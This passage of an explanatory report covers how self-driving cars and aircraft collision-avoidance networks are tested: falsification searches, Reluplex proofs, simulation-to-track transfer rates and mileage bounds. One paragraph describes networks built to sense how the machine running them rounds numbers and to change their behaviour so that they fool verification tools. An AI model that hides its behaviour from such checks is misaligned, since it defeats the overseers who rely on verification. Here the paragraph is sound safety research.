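The last version handled the runway crossing better but did worse than the second and third on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the version trained on random conditions and trained it further with extra images of only the crossing, where the system had failed. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, while the same number of extra general images raised it to 85%.

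Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and they say a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The new training images came from the same simulator and range of conditions as the tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to another airport or a real camera.

### Who decides what may vary?

An optimiser varies only the parameters it is given. The crossing search above couldn't discover that the software mishandles a person pushing a bicycle, because the bicycle isn't one of its two parameters. The Apollo experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues had a similar limit. It kept the jaywalking scene fixed while looking for dangerous kinds of error, so it couldn't reveal dangerous kinds of street.

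*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes using a language model to help with this step for drones. A developer describes the aim in ordinary language, such as following a missing person through a forested canyon in wind and with poor satellite positioning. The model turns this into a structured scenario that lists the mission, the surroundings, anything that moves, and the stresses to apply, then translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator. If the drone loses the person, the model examines the record of the test and suggests new ones, with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of positioning, for example.

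This is still a design, and Agrawal and colleagues report no test results. They estimate from initial interviews with practitioners that automation could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%. They warn that a language model may invent an explanation for a failure or misread a scenario, so they want developers to review everything it proposes. Even if the design works, it doesn't replace the optimiser, because they list how to choose the next test on a limited budget as an open problem.

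### What a proof adds and what it leaves out

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that stress testing can miss failures because it doesn't cover every scenario, so it can't provide guarantees. A proof can provide them, within its assumptions. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which gives turn instructions instead of telling a pilot to climb or descend.

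ACAS Xu looked up its instructions in a table of more than 2 GB. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 nodes. A node is "on" if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input along, and otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once you choose which nodes are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can solve, but there are $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible choices. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows nodes to have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a node into "on" and "off" cases only when repeated repairs fail.

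They checked ten statements about the networks by searching for an input that would make each one false. If the program shows that no such input exists, the statement holds for every input it covers.

| Statement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
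| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two statements) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Broken |
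| Four further statements about particular regions | 1 each | Proved |

The 35 broken cases were acceptable behaviour. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away, which the statement had not allowed for. The other broken statement exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

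These proofs cover what a network advises in a single situation, but they don't show whether following its advice for two minutes keeps the aircraft apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that it does. They assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with its advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every possible near-collision, and worked backwards to see whether any path led there from outside the system's range.

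They usually found such a path within a minute. When they replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steered it back. In another, an intruder came into range about 18 km away and the network commanded a turn at once, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. A network can therefore satisfy a requirement such as "turn if an intruder is ahead" and still let the aircraft collide.

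Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h) by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks.

They also compared their method with random simulation. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near-collisions on average. For aircraft converging from different heights, the same number usually produced none. A tester who ran only the second set would probably have declared the system safe.

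A proof about a network's mathematics may also not hold for the computer that runs it, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect how a computer rounds and orders calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verification tool they tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, so the result mainly matters for networks from an untrusted supplier. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding kept their program from giving a full guarantee.

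Proof tools have improved since 2017. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compare seven of them on benchmarks that include image classifiers and the ACAS Xu networks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it, because anyone can check that input by running the network once. Like the 2017 study, though, the competition checks only a network's outputs, not the behavior of the vehicle it steers. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies formal analysis to the whole TaxiNet loop, but only with the aircraft's position and heading reduced to a limited set of values.

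### How a search can mislead

A search often finds the same failure many times. In the crossing example, the lowest possible score is −6.5, and the car gets it whenever $g = 24/w + 1.5$. That includes a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s with the car 25.5 metres away, one walking at 2 m/s with the car 13.5 metres away, and endless other cases, all caused by the same flaw. In the ACAS X comparison, the 28 failures came from only ten starting situations. When Fremont and colleagues let an optimiser concentrate on TaxiNet's failures, it placed 79% of its tests on the 200 metres around the runway crossing.

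Testers can count the causes of failure instead of the failing runs. Lee and colleagues sorted their failures involving two aircraft by hand into groups such as badly timed crossings and high turn rates. Testers can also add a term to the search score that rewards unexplored conditions, as Corso and colleagues describe, or they can fix the first flaw and search again.

Faults in the simulator can also mislead testers. An optimiser searches for the lowest score, including in situations that the simulator models wrongly. Some of the ACAS X failures involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes such blunders less likely. The simulator left out this effect, so these failures looked more likely than they are. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%,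 so Fremont and colleagues raised their lower limit. Otherwise, many of their "light rain" tests would have been dry.

Testers can guard against failures that occur only in the model by replaying each one in a more faithful model. Bak and Tran did this when they ran their rounded encounters on the original networks. Testers can also switch off a suspected effect, as Fremont and colleagues did with shadows, to see whether it causes the failure in the simulator. They may still need a test with real equipment to show that the effect matters outside the simulator.

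Some failures are crashes that no driver could avoid. Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing runs out at 3 m/s when the car is 6 metres away. The robustness is −3, but even a car that reacted immediately would need 8 metres to stop. Testers can rerun the failure with an ideal driver and set it aside if that driver also crashes. Lee and colleagues' comparison of ACAS X with TCAS does something similar, because it keeps only failures that another real system avoided. Testers can also penalise unlawful behaviour by other road users, as Corso and colleagues report, so that the search doesn't produce failures simply by making them break the law.

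The result of comparing a car with an ideal driver depends on whether the test lets that driver approach more slowly. At 6 m/s instead of 8, the car would have stopped in 5.25 metres and missed the running pedestrian. A test that fixes the approach speed will classify this crash as unavoidable. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash fixed the speed in this way.

### How close the tested systems were to real use

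The table puts the system closest to service first.

| System tested | Study | Relation to a fielded system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Lee and colleagues | In service; the FAA supplied the program | 39 failures that ACAS X avoided, in 27,000 selected runs |
| ACAS X | Lee and colleagues | Prototypes of a system that later became a standard | 28 failures that TCAS avoided, in 27,000 selected runs |
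| Apollo | Piazzoni and colleagues | Complete open-source driving program with modelled sensor errors | Within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of camera runs |
| TaxiNet | Fremont and colleagues | Industrial prototype not intended for service | 45% of random runs broke the rule |
| ACAS Xu networks with simulated aircraft | Bak and Tran | Early prototype with idealised flight | Near-collisions, usually found within a minute |
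| ACAS Xu networks alone | Katz and colleagues | Early prototype with no aircraft | Most statements proved, two broken |
| AutonomyLens | Agrawal and colleagues | Design for a testing tool | No system tested yet |

All of these results come from simulation or calculation, and none concerns a robotaxi that carries passengers. Only the first two rows provide much evidence about a system that people were using or about to use, and even those failures depend on a model of how pilots fly. The results for TaxiNet and ACAS Xu show that the methods can find and explain faults, but the failure rates apply only to those prototypes. For instance, the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found don't show that a finished ACAS Xu would have them.

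The order also affects how effective the methods look. Random runs were enough to expose failures in TaxiNet, while the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS took thousands of directed searches to find 28 failures, which the researchers judged operationally rare. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a search method that does well on a prototype will probably find much less in a mature system, where its users need it most.

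## Do failures found in simulation also happen in the real world?

A failure in a simulator is a prediction that the real system will fail in the same situation. Such predictions are much better than guesses, but they are often wrong. In one test-track experiment, a full-size car failed in five of the eight runs where simulation had predicted a failure.

The errors come from the simulation gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it misleads testers. If the simulator is easier than the real world, testers gain false confidence because the system passes tests that it would fail on the road. Failures that occur only in simulation are false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults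 that don't exist.

### Where the gap comes from

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe the same car as before, which approaches a crossing at 8 m/s and needs 8 metres to stop in the simulator.

| Source of the gap | In the simulator | On the road | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | The pedestrian is clearly visible | Glare delays detection by 0.3 seconds | 2.4 metres more to stop |
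| Vehicle dynamics | The car brakes at 8 m/s² | A damp road allows only 6 m/s² | 1.3 metres more to stop |
| Timing | Commands reach the brakes at once | The computer and brakes add 0.1 seconds | 0.8 metres more to stop |
| Other road users | The pedestrian keeps walking | The pedestrian sees the car and freezes | The lane stays blocked |
| Choice of scenarios | Every pedestrian is on foot | Someone pushes a bicycle | No simulated run covers it |

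Whether a simulation error matters depends on the car's safety margin. If the simulated car stops with 10 metres to spare, the glare, the damp road and the delay together would not cause a collision, but with 1 metre to spare, the damp road alone would. A simulated street can also look wrong to a person without changing how the car behaves.

Few studies trace an error to a changed test result. Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compare sensor data or perception results, and 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only eight report how often the system passed, failed or had to hand over control.

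### From a simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI, the toolkit from the TaxiNet study, to find failures in simulation and then repeated them with a real car. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They had first built a simulated copy of part of the site from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

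In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car had to be within 0.4 metres of the bumper for the run to count as unsafe.

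About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests for the track and ran each two to five times, using a motorised platform to pull a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred in 62.5% of runs, and simulated passes held in 93.3%. One of the five recurring failures was a collision. The car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. In the one pass that didn't hold, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

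With so few runs, both percentages are rough. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 24% to 91% for failures and 68% to almost 100% for passes. Runs of the same test are probably not independent, which widens the uncertainty. Still, the simulation results were clearly related to what happened on the track. If they were unrelated, five or more of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight less than 1% of the time.

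Some of the disagreement between the simulation and track results came from how the track tests were run. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. In five runs of one test, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Other possible causes were GPS errors in the car's starting position, sparser lidar data in the simulator, and the different computers that ran Apollo.

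To separate the simulator's errors from those caused by the trigger, the researchers simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual movements. Even then, the largest difference between the simulated and real cars was 5 to 11 on a measure that combines distance in metres and time in seconds. The five simulations of each run differed from one another by only 1 to 4. In some runs the simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

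The recordings suggest that faulty planning made four of the six track runs unsafe, as Apollo switched between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and overtaking it. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so the car may have failed for other reasons in the simulator.

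The experiment is dated because it used a version of Apollo from January 2019. Such comparisons have probably stayed small because of the labor they require. For this one, eight people spent half a day setting up the track and another half-day on about 25 runs.

### How many failures does a simulated campaign miss?

The two transfer rates make it possible to estimate what a larger campaign would miss. Suppose a company runs 10,000 simulated tests (an invented number) and 2% of them fail, as in the track experiment. That gives 200 alarms and 9,800 passes. If $r$ is the share of failures that recur and $h$ the share of passes that hold, then

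$$\text{false alarms} = 200\,(1 - r), \qquad \text{missed failures} = 9{,}800\,(1 - h).$$

With $r = 62.5\%$, 125 alarms are real and 75 are false. The number of missed failures depends heavily on $h$:

| Share of passes that hold | Missed failures | Share of real failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3% (the track result) | 653 | 16% |
| 99% (invented) | 98 | 56% |
| 99.9% (invented) | 10 | 93% |

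At a hold rate of 93.3%, the campaign would find only about one in six real failures, because passes far outnumber alarms. The top row is probably too pessimistic, because two-thirds of the track runs that tested simulated passes came from cases close to failure, and most passes in a large campaign would be clearer than that. But five track runs of clear passes are far too few to tell a hold rate of 99% from one of 99.9%.

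Testers tend to check simulated failures on a track, which measures $r$. To estimate how many failures the simulation misses, they also have to run a random sample of the simulated passes on the track, and most of those runs will be uneventful.

### Small cars, real and simulated

Using a small car is a cheaper way to get more comparisons. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Mind the Gap!*, 2021) drove a one-sixteenth-scale car around an 11-metre track and its simulated copy around a matching virtual track. They distorted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changed brightness. Testing three neural networks under 95 distortions gave 285 pairs of laps, each with one real and one simulated lap.

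The result was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 58% of pairs, worse on the real car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. The difference was particularly large when brightness was changed, with one network completing 7 of 15 such laps in simulation but only 1 of 15 on the real track. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, 61 (71%) also succeeded in reality and 25 failed. Subtracting the published totals suggests that about nine in ten simulated failures also happened on the real car.

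This reverses the pattern from GoMentum, where predicted passes were more reliable than predicted failures. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the tests were. The small car failed nearly three-quarters of its real laps, so a predicted failure was usually right and a predicted pass was often wrong. A transfer rate therefore depends on the tests as well as the simulator, and testers can't assume it will hold for an easier or harder set.

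In another experiment, the same simulator exaggerated the harm from an attack. Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to make the networks steer the wrong way. The attack did more harm in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs of laps and never did more harm on the real car, perhaps because noise in the real images weakened the pattern.

The study's evidence about simulators is limited because the researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images and drove each lap only once. Some differences between the real and virtual cars may therefore come from the networks or from chance. On normal laps, the steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed, which a comparison of the networks' outputs alone would have missed.

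The networks' uncertainty helped identify doubtful simulated passes. If the researchers had repeated only the passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures with 42 real laps instead of 86.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025), a successor study, adds settings between pure simulation and reality. One puts a physical vehicle in the loop with a simulation, and another uses mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements. The study tests two driving systems on a small indoor car and identifies conditions in which failures don't carry over from one setting to another. Tests on small cars at low speed still provide little evidence about how a two-tonne car brakes in the rain.

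### One test, two simulators

Testers without a test track can at least check one simulator against another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They searched for PeVi failures in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and ran each simulator's tests in the other. They counted a failure when PeVi did not detect a pedestrian in a collision or near miss.

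Of 229 failures found in the simulator PreScan, 78 (34%) recurred in a second simulator, Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. The researchers had used a straight road without buildings or shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, but the simulators still moved cars and pedestrians differently. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that didn't recur, the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Only one diagnosis held in both simulators, that PeVi fails when the car travels at 72 km/h or more.

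Those simulator versions are several years old, but later researchers have built on the idea of comparing results. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) presents a method that prioritizes failures that two simulators agree on. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a digital twin of a small car better than either did alone. But the digital twin is itself a simulation, so this doesn't show that agreement predicts real failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also describes using agreement to filter out unreliable results. This can remove false alarms but can't find a failure that both simulators miss.

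### When the same simulator disagrees with itself

Some tests are "flaky", meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail with identical settings. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

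*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives image rendering, physics calculations and programs that run at the same time as possible causes of flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next. The system under test can also be the cause. In one of the paper's examples, lift-control software uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its decisions vary even in a perfectly repeatable simulator. They would also vary in a real building, so a tester who discarded the flaky tests would discard real behaviour.

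Flakiness can look like a simulation gap. If a test fails 20% of the time both in simulation and on the track, there is no gap, but one run in each will still give different results $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of the time. Testers need repeated runs in both settings to tell chance from a fault in the simulator.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In reconstruction, engineers rebuild a recorded crash in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with the automated system and run the scene again. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, did this for fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, 2021). They left out crashes that Waymo's cars could not have encountered at the time, such as those outside the operating domain (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021).

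The researchers simulated the remaining 72 crashes with Waymo's software in place of each vehicle's driver in turn, which produced 91 simulations, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and an estimated 82% when it replaced the other driver. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the software avoided every crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

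The perfect score for drivers who started a crash is less surprising than it sounds, because software that stops at red lights removes the cause of a crash that began with a person running one. The 82% comes from a harder test, but it depends on how other people would have behaved. The record shows how someone moved in front of the original driver, but not how they would have moved in front of a car that braked earlier. A simulator can repeat the recorded movement, which assumes the person would not have reacted to the change, or use a model of human reactions, which assumes the model is right.

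Repeating the movement can make the software look worse or better than it is. A pedestrian who would have stopped on seeing the car brake walks into it instead, and one who would have frozen in the lane keeps walking to safety.

The timing of the two vehicles also matters. A slower car might reach a junction three seconds later and miss the crash, but on another day the same delay could put it in a different driver's path. Scanlon and colleagues used a new method to align the simulated drive with the reconstructed crash. The test needs some step like this to measure how the software responds to danger.

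Waymo later used reconstructed Chandler crashes to compare its software with a model of an attentive human driver. Waymo notes that this model uses the car's own behaviour up to the start of the conflict. The comparison therefore takes the approach speed as given, as did Waymo's comparison in the case of the child in Santa Monica.

Reconstruction is also biased because every crash in the set is one that human drivers failed to avoid. The set leaves out situations that people handle easily and software handles badly, such as a flooded lane or a person trapped under the car. The Chandler study shows that Waymo's software would probably have prevented many deaths, but it doesn't measure how many new crashes the software might cause.

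### Simulators that learn from recordings

Newer simulators learn part of the scene from data. A world model, for example, is a neural network trained on recorded drives to generate what a car's sensors would detect next, given the car's actions. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors at once. Such models could narrow the gap between simulated and real sensor images, because their scenes can look much more like real recordings than hand-built scenes do.

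When the tested car leaves the recorded path, for example by swerving where the original car drove straight on, no recording shows what its cameras would have seen or how the driver behind would have reacted. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking how well the simulator handles new viewpoints, other people's reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They also want developers to keep the data for these checks separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software. Otherwise the simulator and the driving software could share a weakness, and the car would pass despite it.

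### Validating the simulator for a particular claim

To validate a simulator, engineers run matching tests in simulation and reality and compare the quantity that matters for their claim, such as stopping distance for a claim about braking. They decide beforehand how much disagreement to accept, repeat the runs, and report both false alarms and missed failures. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, recommend such comparisons and a justification for any claim that goes beyond the tested conditions.

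The car-rating organisation Euro NCAP also checks simulation models against physical tests. Its procedure allows simulated perception to be perfect, which Lambertenghi and colleagues consider acceptable for the procedure's limited purpose. A model that passes can support a claim about how a car brakes once it has detected a pedestrian, but not about whether the car would detect the pedestrian in fog. Any such validation may need repeating when the driving software, the sensors or the simulator changes.

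Matched tests can also correct a biased simulator. The review mentions a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. In its basic form, the estimate is

$$\hat{m} = \bar{y} + \beta\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{matched}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average real result in the matched tests, $\bar{s}_{\text{matched}}$ is the average simulated result in the same tests, and $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated average over the whole campaign. The factor $\beta$ reflects how closely real and simulated results move together.

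Suppose the closest distance to a pedestrian averages 5.0 metres in the real runs, 6.0 metres in the matching simulations and 6.4 metres over the whole campaign. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 5.4 metres. The simulator's one-metre overestimate cancels out, provided that the matched tests are a random sample of the campaign. If real and simulated results are unrelated, $\beta$ is zero and the simulations don't improve the estimate.

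An imperfect simulator is good enough for finding faults when engineers can confirm each one by other means, because a false alarm only wastes their time. It can also be good enough for comparing two conditions. The *Fail2Drive* (2026) benchmark runs driving software in CARLA on pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, where one route contains an unfamiliar change. Many of the simulator's errors affect both routes equally, so a drop in performance probably comes from the change. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its scores carry over to real roads. Comparing two software versions is similar, unless the new version changes something that the simulator represents badly, such as how the car detects people in glare.

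Claiming that a car is safe because it passed in simulation is much harder to justify, since missed failures matter more than false alarms. Enough matched runs can support such a claim for a narrow set of scenes. Estimating a crash rate for public roads also requires scenes in the proportions in which they occur there, and a search for failures distorts those proportions by design.

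## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, so the number soon exceeds what anyone can test. Road deaths are so rare that a fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles of testing, and some aircraft software would need more hours than any fleet could fly before the software is released.

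### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every run fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the tester asks how large $p$ could be before such a result would be implausibly lucky. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

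For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs at a crossing, for example, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from 300 clean runs. The 95% confidence means only that a system with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

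If the system fails once during testing, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the tester needs over 50% more runs to support the same claim. With two failures, it rises to about 6.3.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this bound to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

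$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate, and to show that it is lower than the human rate.

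| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

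The mileage in the second row is so large because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the test would need 215 billion miles for the same chance of detecting the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before they sell the cars. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. At the speed and hours Kalra and Paddock assumed, the 3,791 driving systems in Waymo's flood recall would cover 275 million miles in about four months, although real taxis spend much of the day parked, charging or waiting. But these taxis carry passengers while they accumulate those miles. RAND had already pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe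 Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that nobody may be able to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many of them are on the roads, and by then the public has taken the risk.

### Why Waymo's mileage does not settle the matter

Waymo's dashboard reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Passing it would not complete the proof.

The record also includes a death, in the motorcycle crash of September 2025. It counts regardless of fault, because the human rate includes every death, whoever caused it. With one death on the record, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 578 million. Even a very safe fleet could easily miss the original target of no deaths in 275 million miles. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human one, it would average 0.6 deaths over that distance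 and have only a 55% chance of having none. The same fleet would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in 578 million miles.

As in any crash comparison, the human-driving death rate needs adjusting for the type of road and the number of vehicles in each crash. The rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats every mile as a trial of the same system. Suppose a company releases new software every three months and its fleet drives 50 million miles between releases (both numbers are invented). If there are no deaths, the evidence for any one release shows only that its death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. Combining releases gives a much lower limit, but only if we assume that no release is worse than the ones before it. Waymo's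 school-bus fault, for example, was introduced in a software release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the system.

The roads change as well. A million dry miles in Phoenix are no evidence about how a car handles a flooded road, and a company that expands into snowy cities or onto freeways starts again with few relevant miles. The miles also aren't fully independent. A single blackout in San Francisco stopped hundreds of Waymo cars, so counting each car as a separate trial would overstate the amount of evidence.

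### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has much stricter targets than road traffic. For the most critical systems on an airliner, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

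By the zero-failure bound, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes the same point for software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would run for 114 years on average before the first failure among them.

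Software usually improves as engineers find and fix its faults, but extrapolating from that improvement does not avoid the wait. The common faults appear early, and each remaining one is harder to find and causes fewer failures. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the required level, which would take 23 repairs. Even if the trend held that far, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same effect in a military-style command and control system, where total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer.

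They also worked out what an observer can conclude with no prior knowledge of the system. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run a billion hours without one.

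These limits are less severe for some systems. Butler and Finelli's million-year figure assumes ten inputs per second. If a system received only one input a day, and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends such testing while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate.

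Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* and said its basic message still held. They had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program checking each run could detect a failure. If that program misses an entire kind of failure, extra runs won't reveal it. Some requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant.

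### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. They may have analysed its design, tested its parts, and built similar systems that worked. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the test results. The usual method starts from a "prior", which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, but few engineers could justify one in that much detail.

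Conservative Bayesian inference, developed in part by Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues, lets engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate", rather than specify a full prior distribution. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

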